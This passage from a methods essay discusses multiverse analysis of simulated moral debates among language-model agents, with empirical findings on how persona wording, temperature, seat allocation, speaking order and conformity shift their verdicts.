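However, few analysts who give each of five theories one seat believe that each deserves a credence of exactly 20%; they choose equal seats for simplicity. Someone whose credence in care ethics is somewhere between 15% and 30% has no strong reason to prefer one allocation within that range to another, so for that person the choice is partly arbitrary. Analysts could also abuse the "substantive" label. If a verdict reverses when care ethics gets a second seat, an analyst could call this a different moral question and not report the reversal.

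Analysts can choose which settings to vary within a multiverse by asking whether a change alters the weight of any moral view. Doubling every theory's seats doesn't change the weights, so panel size can vary as a nuisance setting. If a change does alter the weights, the analyst should run a separate multiverse for each weighting and report them all. Suppose prevention wins 90% of debates with equal seats and 20% with extra seats for virtue ethics and care ethics. Pooling equal numbers of debates from the two allocations gives 55%, which looks like a toss-up even though the verdict is fairly stable under each. An analyst with a range of credences can include every allocation within that range and report having done so.

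The right classification also depends on the claim under test. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* (2026), point out that an analyst criticising a study can reasonably include analyses that address different questions, if researchers might plausibly have tried them. So if a hospital board cites a "four out of six" vote, a critic could pool all the panels the board might have assembled, to argue that it could have got another answer by choosing a different panel. The same pooled figure would be a poor guide for someone with settled views about how much weight each theory deserves.

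### Checking that two personas state the same doctrine

Short et al. distinguish defensible options, which a researcher could justify using alone, from equivalent ones. Two defensible options can still measure different things. In a memory test, for example, the proportion of correct answers measures overall accuracy, while another common score corrects for a person's tendency to say "yes". Persona wordings have the same problem when their writers interpret contractualism differently.

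Blind raters can help detect this. The analyst gives several philosophers all the candidate wordings, unlabelled and mixed with decoys that express neighbouring doctrines, such as a Kantian persona among the contractualist ones. The raters don't know how agents given each wording voted. For each wording, they say which doctrine it expresses and what an agent who followed it should conclude in a set of test cases. They also rate its forcefulness, its emotional tone and how willing it would make an agent to concede.

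The test cases matter because raters may give two personas the same label while overlooking a difference between them. Under Lee and colleagues' contractualist persona, the agent must not fall back on a permission to favour its own concerns. A shorter persona might only tell the agent to choose principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Raters would probably call both contractualist. But in a test case about whether someone may refuse a large sacrifice that would save a stranger, only the shorter persona would leave the agent free to defend refusal by appealing to that permission.

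The test cases should exclude the mining case. If the analyst kept only the wordings that led agents to vote for prevention, the verdict would be the same under every wording by construction. Del Giudice and Gangestad avoided this problem in their simulation by judging the doubtful biomarker on its correlations with the other biomarkers and a related gene, and not on its correlation with depression, the outcome of interest. Similarly, an analyst can have single agents answer other dilemmas under each wording, and set in advance how closely the answers must agree.

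A small panel of raters can miss a real difference between wordings. If a fifth of competent readers would see a different doctrine in one of the wordings, a panel of five has a 33% chance of including none of those readers (0.8⁵), and a panel of ten has an 11% chance. Language models cost less than human raters, but one that shares the debaters' base model may misread the wordings in the same way. When human raters split, the choice of wording is best classified as Type U, with a separate result for each reading.

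Even wordings that pass will differ in some respects. Short et al. report that some researchers therefore object to the word "equivalent", and that others would treat equivalence as a matter of degree. In practice, the remaining differences between persona wordings must give no reason to expect a different moral conclusion.

### How near-copies inflate the survival rate

Suppose an analyst tries four wordings of the contractualist persona, keeps everything else fixed and finds that prevention wins under three of them, a survival rate of 75%. The analyst then makes six near-copies of one favourable wording, changing "must" to "should" in one and swapping two sentences in another. Prevention wins under all six, which raises the survival rate to 90% (9 of 10), although the original unfavourable wording still reverses the verdict. Six near-copies of the unfavourable wording would instead have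 lowered the rate to 30% (3 of 10).

A large multiverse can also make the inflated figure look more precise. Suppose the other settings have 64 combinations and only the contractualist wording affects the verdict. Four wordings then give 256 debates, and ten give 640. The usual formula for the standard error of a percentage, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives 2.7 percentage points for the 256 debates and 1.2 for the 640. But the formula assumes independent results, and results from near-identical wordings aren't independent. Short et al. warn against treating overlapping specifications as independent samples, and add that the overlap can make results look more robust than they are.

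Simonsohn and colleagues exclude redundant specifications from the start, but redundancy is harder to judge between two persona wordings than between two versions of a logarithm. Short et al. recommend measuring and reporting how similar the specifications are. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) proposes measuring the distance between specifications by the statistical conclusions each one supports. An analyst could also measure how much the persona texts overlap, but overlap is an imperfect guide because adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning and barely changes its wording. Ratings of the doctrine are a useful second measure.

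The analyst can then group the near-copies and give each group equal weight. In the example, the seven similar wordings form one group with a survival rate of 100%. Two other groups also have 100% and the unfavourable wording has 0%, so the average is again 75%. If near-copies disagree, the analyst should report this separately, because the group average may hide a verdict that depends on a change as small as "must" to "should".

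Rohrer and colleagues describe a "possibilistic" alternative to counting results in a multiverse, in which any result that occurs even once is treated as a possible answer. Adding near-copies of a favourable wording doesn't affect this reading, because the unfavourable wording is still in the set. But a single bad specification can cast doubt on a sound verdict, so keeping bad specifications out matters even more than it does with counting. Because the choice of set matters under both readings, it helps to report which settings go with which verdicts, as Linde and colleagues recommend. They draw a decision tree of all the choices and prune it until the most important ones remain.

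### Has the analyst's freedom only moved up a level?

An analyst running a multiverse analysis can still pick a favourable set of specifications. Rohrer and colleagues warn that "every researcher may end up with their own multiverse", even without any attempt to cheat. They mention the dispute over teenagers and technology. Amy Orben, in *Improving Transparency*, reports a specification-curve analysis of three datasets with 355,358 participants, in which technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. Twenge and colleagues disagreed with some of her choices, ran their own specification curve on the same datasets and found a substantial negative association between social media use and well-being among girls. Part of the disagreement is about whether to study all technology use among all teenagers or social media use among girls, so neither curve refutes the other.

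Del Giudice and Gangestad reply that analysts who use their types must justify each classification publicly, with evidence or theory, so readers can challenge it. Rohrer and colleagues are less confident. They expect Type U decisions to be common and note that researchers who have not registered their plans could label options equivalent or not to suit their results.

Registering the set of settings in advance prevents some selective reporting. An analyst who has registered ten wordings, for example, can't leave out the three that gave an unwanted verdict without readers being able to tell. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest preregistering the whole specification curve, and Short et al. want the registration to cover the reasons for including and excluding options as well as the planned analysis. *The Systematic Multiverse Analysis Registration Tool (SMART) for Defining Multiverse Analyses*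 presents software to help with registration.

Registration offers weaker protection for simulated debates than for new surveys. A survey researcher can register a plan before anyone has answered a question, but an analyst could cheaply run a few hundred debates in private, learn which wordings favour prevention, and then register those wordings. One remedy is to register a procedure for writing the personas and have someone else follow it. Another is to commit to using a base model that its developer has not yet released, although successive models may share some leanings.

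People who disagree can also propose the settings. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses to Explore the Impact of Different Data-Processing and Analysis* (2025) describes how to build a multiverse from many people's suggestions and demonstrates the procedure on a psychology project covering many languages. For the mining case, a philosopher who favours rescue and one who favours prevention could each propose two wordings of every persona. No one person would then choose all the wordings, but each philosopher would have a reason to submit ones that weaken the other side. Equal quotas and blind raters would limit this. The two might still share an assumption, such as that the five theories are the right five, which neither's wordings would test.

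The analyst can also report nested sets of settings, starting with those that almost everyone would call nuisances and adding more disputed ones step by step. The figures below are invented, with the same number of seeds for each specification.

| Settings that vary | Specifications | Debates ending in prevention |
|---|---|---|
| 6 speaking orders, 2 temperatures | 12 | 92% |
| The same, with 4 checked sets of persona wordings | 48 | 81% |
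| The same, with 3 seat allocations and 2 aggregation rules | 288 | 58% |

A reader who thinks seat allocation is a moral choice can use the 81% figure, and one who thinks the board could just as well have seated a different panel can use 58%. They can disagree about the boundary without a new analysis, so nested sets are the most direct answer to the objection. Larger sets can mislead, however, because most of their specifications are new. Of the 288 specifications in the last row, 240 have a different seat allocation or aggregation rule from the first 48, and only about 53% of debates under these 240 end in prevention. The analyst should also report this 53% and the result for each allocation and rule.

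With nested sets, the analyst still has to decide which settings to add first. Adding seat allocation before persona wording would change the figure for the middle set, even with the same debates, so the registration should also specify the order.

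## How wording, temperature and random sampling change a model's moral answers

Experiments that put moral questions to a single model, without any debate, help an analyst decide which settings need many options in a multiverse and which need only a few. Suppose an analyst gives one model the same prompt 100 times, asking whether the mining region should rescue the trapped miner, and 70 answers favour rescue (the numbers are invented). The answers vary by chance, since the prompt didn't change. If an equivalent prompt then yields only 40 answers for rescue, wording matters too. If 60% of answers still favour rescue after averaging over many wordings, the model has a steady lean that rewording doesn't remove. A study that asks each question once, in one form, can't separate these three effects.

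### Asking the question the other way round

In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 dilemmas to several language models and to 285 Americans. In the moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed doing nothing, and more often than people did, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. In a follow-up with 474 people, the researchers reworded the dilemmas so that "yes" to one version meant the same as "no" to another. Most of the models leaned towards "no" in both versions, so the rewording reversed their advice. People showed no such bias.

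Cheung and colleagues tested GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, according to Dolan (2025) in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*. For everyday dilemmas from an online forum, 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports a gap between "yes" and "no" of 4.6 percentage points in people and 9.8 to 33.7 points in the four models. Cheung and colleagues also compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained as a chatbot had both biases, but Dolan reports that the version without that training didn't, and neither did one trained on data from psychology experiments. Chatbot training is therefore a likely cause, at least in this family of models.

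Lee and colleagues measured omission bias on a larger scale, with 218 pairs of dilemmas. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend knows how to end its suffering. In the first version, the friend will act only if the driver says so. In the second, the friend will act unless the driver objects. Someone who answers "no" to both lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second. The 13 models tested answered "no" to both versions in 6% (GPT-4o) to 55% (Gemma 3 12B) of pairs. Gemini 2.0 Flash also had only 6%, but it answered "yes" to both versions in 23% of pairs, so a low share of double "no" answers doesn't guarantee consistency.

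The mining case has the same weakness. Omission bias favours prevention if the region has already ordered the safety equipment, and rescue if a rescue team is about to go down. A multiverse needs both framings in equal numbers, so that the bias favours each option equally often.

Prompts meant to improve the answers can also shift them. When Lee and colleagues told eight models to think step by step, the average share of double "no" answers fell from 30% to 14%, but double "yes" answers rose from 6% to 14%. Telling the models to give a tentative answer and then argue against it raised the average double "no" share to 40%. Asking for a general moral principle before the answer lowered it to 21% but raised Llama 3.1 8B's share from 49% to 90%, so an analyst can't assume that an instruction affects every base model the same way.

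### Labels, layout and point of view

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, asked models what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do when every option kills someone. They wrote 16 prompts with the same meaning but different option labels ("Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)"), option order, punctuation and small details of phrasing. Llama 2 7B gave the same answer to all 16 prompts in none of the scenarios, Mistral 7B in 0.01%, Llama 3 8B in 1.3% and Llama 3.1 70B in 12.6%. For the largest model, swapping the labels changed 37% of answers, while changing the separator between sections changed about 11%. The comparison doesn't include an unchanged repeat of the original prompt, so chance accounts for an unknown part of these figures.

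Oh and Demberg also found that the placement of options had created apparent moral preferences in an earlier study by Takemoto. Takemoto's scenario generator put the option that spared more people under "Case 1" three times as often as under "Case 2", and did the same with the option that spared pets. A model that nearly always answered "Case 1" therefore appeared to favor saving more lives and saving pets. A ballot that always lists "rescue" before "prevention" could mislead an analyst in the same way.

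This work built on general findings about prompts. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), by Scherrer and colleagues, supplied a large set of scenarios sorted by ambiguity, including the 680 from which Lee and colleagues built their pairs. Röttger and colleagues showed that asking a model for its opinion directly can produce a different answer from giving it a hypothetical scenario on the same topic. Researchers have since measured how much each kind of change affects a model's answers.

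*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) provides the most useful comparison. In that study, four models judged 2,939 personal conflicts from the same forum at a temperature of 0.4. They could blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or give no verdict. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that changed.

| What changed | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5 | All |
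|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (any disagreement among three runs) | 3.9 | 6.2 | 13.4 | 9.8 | 8.3 |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.3 | 7.1 | 8.2 | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| A cue about who was to blame | 12.1 | 10.7 | 10.6 | 10.0 | 10.8 |
| The narrator's point of view | 17.2 | 22.8 | 27.0 | 30.2 | 24.3 |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 39 | 11 | 19 | 21 | 22.5 |
| Explanation before verdict | 21 | 13 | 27 | 30 | 22.8 |
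| No instructions or fixed answers | 47 | 53 | 51 | 69 | 55 |

Trivial edits probably have a small effect of their own, although Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat them as noise because their 7.5% rate of changed verdicts is below the 8.3% for repeats. But the 8.3% counts any disagreement among three runs of the same prompt, while the 7.5% compares one run of each edited version with the majority verdict of those three. If a case has two plausible verdicts, a fourth run of the original prompt would differ from that majority only a third to two-thirds as often as the three runs disagree, or about 3% to 6% of the time. Point of view and the instructions clearly have larger effects than trivial edits.

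A cue such as "everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" might count as evidence, so a model that changes its verdict in response isn't necessarily making a mistake. Moving the same instructions to the system prompt (a message the model receives before the conversation) adds no evidence, yet it changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts. Debate designers often put personas in the system prompt, so the analysis should vary where the persona goes too.

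The 55% in the last row needs more caution. Without instructions to judge, the models often gave practical advice instead of a verdict, and another model had to sort their replies into the five verdicts. Two people who checked a sample of 100 replies, chosen to include many ambiguous ones, agreed only 66% of the time, so some of the apparent changes may be sorting errors.

*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) shows how a refusal can look like a moral position. It repeats an experiment from *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, in which a reasoning model (one that works through a problem before answering) gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o. One dilemma is whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people. GPT-4o answered the original prompt, "Should I pull the lever?", with "yes" 14% of the time and "no" only 17% of the time.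 Most of its other replies were refusals or gave no clear answer. When asked instead whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, it answered "yes" 99% of the time.

Asking whether an act is permissible isn't strictly equivalent to asking whether someone should do it, since an act can be permissible without being what someone should do. The distinction could matter in the footbridge dilemma, where saving the others requires pushing a person to their death. GPT-4o-mini said "yes" 92% of the time when asked if this was permissible, and at most 7% of the time under the other three wordings. On the trolley problem, however, GPT-4o's share of "yes" answers rose from 14% to 100% when the question kept "Should I" but described the case in full.

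A model's answers can also change from one date to another. Himmelreich sent the original trolley prompt to the same version of GPT-4o on two dates nine days apart, and the share of "yes" answers fell from 30% to 14%. An analyst who tests one persona wording this week and another next week could mistake such a change for an effect of the wording.

Paraphrasing has had less effect in some tests of newer models. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested two phrasings of each of ten scenarios on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3.5. Each model gave the same verdict to both phrasings for at least nine scenarios. Ten pairs are too few to estimate a precise rate, but together with the table they suggest that an analyst should use fewer runs to test synonyms and more to test framing, point of view and the form of the answer.

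### Repeats and temperature

Madur ran every prompt three times. Depending on the model and whether reasoning was on, the verdict varied between runs in 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios. Some of this variation occurred at a temperature of zero. A model nearly always gives the same answer on many of these scenarios, so the results don't show that three repeats are enough for a hard case such as the trapped miner.

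Van Nuenen and Sachdeva fixed the temperature at 0.4, and Oh and Demberg fixed it at 0.6, so neither experiment can show how temperature affects the answers. The formula for temperature implies that, for a one-word vote, changing the temperature changes how often repeated runs disagree but not which answer is most likely.

A debate is different because agents speak before they vote, so changing the temperature can change which option wins. Suppose a speech can open in three ways. One has a probability of 40% and always leads to a vote for rescue, while the other two have 30% each and always lead to a vote for prevention (again, the numbers are invented). At a temperature of 1, prevention gets 60% of the votes. By the same formula, it still leads with 53% at 0.5, but rescue leads with 61% at 0.25. Close to zero, the vote is almost always for rescue. Because the most likely opening can lead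 to the less common conclusion, an analyst should check more than one temperature, even when repeated runs at each temperature agree well.

### Separating a lean from the wording

In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models on 20 dilemmas in 1.35 million trials at a temperature of 1. Each dilemma has one option that produces the greatest net benefit and another that follows a moral rule.

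To measure a model's lean, Huang first had it rate how acceptable each option was, using 24 combinations of numerical scale and wording. The lean, *θ*, is the average rating of the cost–benefit option minus the average rating of the rule-following option. It runs from −1 to 1, and zero means the model is indifferent.

Huang then asked yes-or-no questions in pairs. Let *p₊* be the chance that the model picks the cost–benefit option when "yes" stands for it, and *p₋* the chance when "no" stands for it. Then

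*z* = *p₊* + *p₋* − 1 and *b* = *p₊* − *p₋*.

Here *z* estimates the lean, and *b* estimates the effect of the word "yes". If a model picks the cost–benefit option 90% of the time when that means answering "yes" and 50% when it means answering "no", *z* and *b* are both 0.4. If it picks the option 70% of the time either way, *z* is still 0.4 but *b* is zero. The same calculation works for other features, such as which option comes first.

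Every model configuration had at least one measurable bias. Some of the smaller ones may be due to chance, since Huang ran many tests without adjusting for their number, but the largest are unlikely to be. With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of −0.91 when Huang reversed the question. Of this, −0.70 came from a bias towards the word "no" and −0.21 from the order of the options.

GPT-5.6-Luna had almost no gap on the same test (−0.08), but it tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, even when the answers were labelled A and B. This tendency measured +0.42, the largest of its kind in the experiment. Huang found it by varying the question, the labels and their order independently. Reversing a yes-or-no question can't reveal it, because both versions have an affirmative answer. If every ballot in the mining case uses the question "Do you support rescue?", such a tendency would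 favour rescue.

Despite these effects, the models had fairly steady preferences. Huang also let them state a decision in their own words and had other models record the option chosen in each reply. Of 23,035 replies, 97.5% contained a clear choice, and the resulting preferences closely matched the ratings (a median correlation of 0.87). This worked better than the free-form condition of van Nuenen and Sachdeva, probably because Huang still described two courses of action and asked for a decision. Agents in a debate could also vote by stating a decision in their own words and having other models record it.

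Models have clearer preferences on some moral choices than on others. Oh and Demberg took scenarios that differed in only one respect and checked whether Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer to three equivalent prompts. The three answers differed in 16% of cases when the choice was between humans and pets, 22% when it was between more and fewer people, and 70% when it was between men and women. Three coin tosses would give mixed results 75% of the time, so the model had almost no preference between men and women.

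*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of this field, describes models as generally consequentialist and averse to harm, but warns that this need not mean they have stable moral beliefs. The level of their moral reasoning also seems to vary little between dilemmas. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), raters scored answers to six dilemmas by stage of moral reasoning, and the average differed by only 0.33 of a stage between the highest- and lowest-scoring dilemmas.

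Repeating a debate with more wordings and random seeds won't reveal a leaning that all its agents share, but repeating it with other base models might. With reasoning off, the five models in Madur's experiment all agreed on 79 of the 100 scenarios. On the other 21, their agreement was close to chance.

### Does reasoning make the answers steadier?

Madur also compared each model with its reasoning on and off. Turning it on changed the verdict in 1% of scenarios for Claude and Gemini, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek and 9% for Qwen. The moral theory given as the basis for the verdict changed more often, in 9% to 19% of scenarios. The average length of the reasoning ranged from 33 tokens (words or parts of words) for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen, so the experiment can't show which model's verdicts are most sensitive to reasoning.

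Reasoning reduces some effects of wording but doesn't remove them. In Huang's experiment, it shrank Claude Sonnet 4.5's gap on reversed questions by 0.70. At the highest reasoning setting tested, GPT-5.6-Luna's tendency to affirm fell from 0.42 to 0.22, but its gap on reversed questions hardly changed. Huang also found that a low reasoning setting often produced no reasoning, as in 99.1% of calls to Claude Sonnet 5. An analyst should therefore record how many reasoning tokens each agent used as well as the setting.

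Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four older reasoning models and found that 19.4% of verdicts changed, not far below the 22% to 28% for ordinary models when only the structure of the instructions varied. *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text and found that larger and newer ones weren't reliably more stable, so a recent base model may still need as many variations as an old one.

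### Are unstable answers close calls?

Mostly, yes. Huang describes the pattern with a logistic curve:

*p₊* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ* + *m*)/*s*)) and *p₋* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ* − *m*)/*s*)).

Here *m* is how far the wording shifts the model's position, and *s* is how gradually its answers change from one option to the other. With *m* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.2, a model close to indifference (*θ* = 0.1) chooses the cost–benefit option 88% of the time under one wording and 27% under the other. A model that leans strongly toward that option (*θ* = 0.9) chooses it 99.8% and 95% of the time. The wording shifts both models' positions by the same amount, but it changes the second model's answers much less.

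Huang's results include examples of both. GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning off was nearly indifferent on 17 of 18 dilemmas, yet its answers hardly changed when the questions were reversed, so its stability was genuine. Gemini 3 Flash also looked stable, but it was nearly indifferent on only three dilemmas, and the fitted curves suggest that its strong leanings concealed large effects. An analyst who tests persona wording on easy dilemmas could therefore conclude that it makes no difference, then see it reverse the verdict in a harder case.

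Van Nuenen and Sachdeva checked the pattern with repeated runs. They asked each model about 200 of the conflicts 15 times and measured the spread of verdicts with normalised entropy,

−(1/log *K*) Σ *p_k* log *p_k*,

where *K* = 5 is the number of possible verdicts and *p_k* is the share of runs that gave verdict *k*. It is zero if all the runs agree and 1 if they spread evenly over the five verdicts. A 10–5 split between two verdicts scores about 0.40. At that level, their model predicts that an edit to the story will change the verdict 35% to 55% of the time, compared with 15% to 25% at a score of 0.05. The spread of repeats is only a moderate guide, however, with correlations from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek in the main analysis (the abstract gives a higher range).

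The other experiments also suggest that changes are concentrated in certain scenarios. In Lee and colleagues' tests, double "no" answers averaged 30% on dilemmas where the moral personas held opposing positions and 12% on a sample of the rest. In Oh and Demberg's tests of Llama 3.1 70B, 12.6% of scenarios kept the same answer under all 15 alternative prompts. Only about 2% would have done so if each prompt had changed answers independently at its own reported rate.

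One exception is GPT-4o-mini, which clearly favored one answer to the footbridge case under three of Himmelreich's wordings but reversed it under the fourth. So agreement between repeats of one prompt doesn't show that a case is clear. A better pilot for the mining case would ask each base model the question in several framings and count how many give a split vote. A split vote means the debates will need many seeds and wordings.

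### Rewording a persona

Rewording a dilemma often changes which outcome a persona favours, even when its instructions give it a fixed moral theory. In Lee and colleagues' data, five personas, all running on GPT-4.1-mini at a temperature of zero, answered both versions of 657 dilemmas. In 183 of these, the personas did not all give the same pair of answers, yet no two consistently favoured opposite outcomes. This can happen only if at least one persona answered "yes" to both versions or "no" to both. So the framing changed which outcome some persona favoured in at least 28% of the dilemmas.

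Lee and colleagues used one wording for each persona, so their data can't show whether rewording the instructions without changing the theory would change the results. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether prompts can reliably make a model represent a particular culture, and whether a model's measured values stay stable when the survey changes. Moral personas depend on similar assumptions. The study concluded that current survey methods have significant limitations and need systematic robustness checks.

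An analyst can test persona wordings by running each one many times on the same question. Suppose a Kantian persona votes for prevention in 80% of runs under one wording and 60% under another. Two runs with different wordings then disagree 44% of the time. Random sampling alone makes two runs with the same wording disagree 32% of the time under the first wording and 48% under the second, an average of 40%. The change of wording therefore adds only 4 percentage points to the disagreement, although it moves the share of votes for prevention by 20 points. With 50 runs per wording, the standard error of that 20-point difference is about 9 points, so the difference would be just large enough to distinguish from chance. With ten runs per wording, the standard error would be 20 points, as large as the difference.

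## How seats, speaking order and voting rules change a group's verdict

In a debate, an agent responds to other agents as well as to the question. The format, the speaking order and the make-up of the panel determine which answers it has read before it votes, and the aggregation rule determines how much its vote counts. Experiments on groups show that each of these can change the outcome. But many of these experiments used factual questions, where a correct answer exists and better arguments tend to support it, so their results may not carry over to moral debates.

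### Answering together or in turn

Sachdeva and van Nuenen compared the synchronous and round-robin formats on 1,000 everyday dilemmas, chosen because human commenters disagreed about them most. Three models debated in pairs. The table gives the synchronous results. A verdict counts as changed if the model moved away from its first-round answer.

| Pair | Agreed in round 1 | Never agreed | Changed verdict |
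|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 | 66.1% | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.0% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.6% | 17.4% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

GPT-4.1 seems hard to sway here, since it changed its verdict in only six of 1,000 debates with Gemini. But when the models answered in turn, it was easily swayed. When Claude spoke first, nearly 90% of its debates with GPT-4.1 ended in agreement in the first round. When GPT-4.1 spoke first, only about 40% did, well below the 66% when neither could see the other's answer. Reading GPT-4.1's verdict may therefore have made Claude more likely to disagree.

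To explain the reversal, Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model that separates a debater's tendency to repeat itself from its tendency to follow others. Each verdict already given in the current round multiplied by 9.20 the odds that GPT-4.1 would give the same verdict. One earlier speaker would therefore raise a 50% chance of giving that speaker's verdict to 90%. The multiplier was 5.21 for Gemini, while Claude's was 1.03, almost no effect. For DeepSeek-V3.2, tested separately, an earlier verdict roughly halved the odds of giving the same one.

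Verdicts from previous rounds had much less influence on GPT-4.1, with a multiplier of 1.30, while its own previous verdict had a multiplier of 8.31. In a synchronous debate, it reads the other side only after giving its own answer. In the first round of a round-robin debate, the second speaker has no earlier answer to repeat. Counting only changes of verdict would miss much of this conformity, because an agent that copies the first speaker straight away never has to change its verdict.

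Announcing a debate can change a model's verdict before any answers are exchanged. Gemini cleared the narrator of blame in about 27% of dilemmas when it judged them alone, but in about 51% in the first round of a synchronous debate, before it had read any other model's answer. The other two models' verdicts shifted much less. Instructions about the aim of the debate also affected how often models agreed. The share of debates between GPT-4.1 and Gemini that never reached agreement fell from 17.4% to 7.3% when the prompt gave agreement the same weight as correctness, and rose from 17.4% to 23.9% with an instruction to convince the opponent.

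Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each debate once, at a temperature of 1, so the averages are more reliable than the verdict on any one dilemma. The results show that format can matter a great deal. But the debaters had different base models and no assigned moral theories, so the results can't show how much format matters for five personas that share a base model.

### Does the first speaker have an advantage?

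Experiments on factual questions suggest that speaking order can change a group's verdict. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, grouped one strong model with two copies of a weaker one and ran every debate with the strong model speaking first and again with it speaking last. The groups answered 798 multiple-choice questions from four tests, with ten pairings of strong and weak models. The majority answer after four rounds became the group's verdict.

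Xu and colleagues measured influence on questions where the two sides gave different answers when asked alone and the group ended with one of those answers. The group chose the strong model's answer on 79.8% of these questions when that model spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last. Accuracy changed much less, from 68.8% to 66.4%, partly because speaking order can affect the result only when the two sides start out disagreeing.

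*Beyond Inefficiency* (2026) reports a similar advantage in two-sided debates, where the agent that opened won more often than chance whichever side it argued. Reading order can have the opposite effect. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which agents wrote their answers independently and the researchers changed only the order in which the others read them. Later answers had more influence. Speaking first shapes what everyone else writes next, whereas coming last in a list of finished answers may simply make an answer more prominent. Even in a synchronous debate, researchers can therefore vary the order in which each agent sees its peers' messages.

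Personality instructions also shifted influence. With the strong model speaking last, telling it to be disagreeable raised its share of contests by 9.6 percentage points, and telling it to be agreeable lowered it by 11.1 points. Each effect is smaller than the 21-point effect of speaking order, but large enough to matter if the personas differ in temperament. A disagreeable Kantian who speaks last might do about as well as an agreeable one who speaks earlier.

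An agent's memory of its own answers may matter even more. In a factual task in *Silent Dissent* (2026), one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, gave in to the majority 8% of the time when it could see its earlier answer and 89% of the time when that answer was hidden. The agents that gave in still represented the premise behind their original answer in their internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text), so an agent may agree publicly without being persuaded. Researchers often shorten transcripts to save computation, and cutting an agent's opening statement could also make it more likely to give in.

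A strong model that speaks first on a factual question can spread a correct argument. Moral debates have no answer key, so it is harder to tell whether the first speaker's advantage comes from good reasons or from position. Sachdeva and van Nuenen's results suggest that position matters in moral debates, but that its effect depends on the model. In their three-way debates, GPT-4.1 steered more than 70% of dilemmas towards clearing the narrator when it spoke first and Claude spoke third. The effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

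In the mining case, giving each of the five personas one turn as the opener would not be enough. If the analyst rotates a fixed order, the Kantian speaks right after the consequentialist in four of the five rotations. Adding the reverse of each rotation makes ten orders, in which the two members of each neighbouring pair speak right after each other equally often, but these are only a small part of the 120 possible orders.

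### Groups of agents with the same base model

Early experiments on simulated debates suggested that agents drift from their assigned personas. *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024) describes debates in which a Republican agent and a Democratic agent discussed gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration with a third agent whose only instruction was "You are an American". Before the debate and after every round, each agent privately rated the severity of the problem from 0 to 10. The researchers averaged the results of 40 debates per experiment, each with a random first speaker and new background stories.

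The third agent's ratings stayed about the same, while the two partisans moved towards them, mostly in the first round. The partisans moved in the same direction when the third agent was absent. Republicans who talked only with other Republicans became more moderate, whereas people in like-minded groups often become more extreme. To check that the base model caused the drift, Taubenfeld and colleagues trained one model on 2,000 answers from a partisan agent. Debaters then drifted towards the model's new bias, although their personas were unchanged.

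The models in that experiment date from 2023, and newer ones may keep to a persona better. But if every agent drifts towards the base model's view, giving Kantians more seats on the panel may change its verdict very little. Randomising the first speaker, as Taubenfeld and colleagues did, keeps speaking order from favouring one side on average. To learn how much order matters, the analyst also has to record each order and compare the results.

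Discussion can also change the judgments of agents that start with no persona. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, by Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, tested six models alone, in pairs and in groups of three. In each group, copies of a single model discussed each dilemma for six rounds, with instructions to work towards a shared judgment, and then privately rated the proposed action from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (acceptable). In personal dilemmas, where someone must directly harm one person to help more people, the models rated the action as more acceptable after group discussion than when they answered alone.

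The pooled effect in personal dilemmas was 0.594 on a log-odds scale. If a model working alone rated an action 5 or higher half the time, this effect would raise the share to about 64%. Gemma 3 had the largest effect in the breakdown by model (1.65), which would raise the share to about 84%. Pairs and groups of three did not differ significantly overall, though GPT-4.1 showed a significant shift only in groups of three. Ratings did not change significantly in impersonal dilemmas, such as whether to flip a switch that diverts the harm.

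In the mining case, the region doesn't directly harm anyone under either option, so the case is closer to the impersonal dilemmas. The cause of the shift also matters, because a group that became more impartial might give more weight to the three unidentified miners, while a group that only became more willing to inflict harm would have no reason to. The paper reports a pooled rise in impartiality, but this doesn't fit well with its results for individual models. None of the six models became significantly more impartial, and three became significantly less so. Five became significantly more accepting of direct harm.

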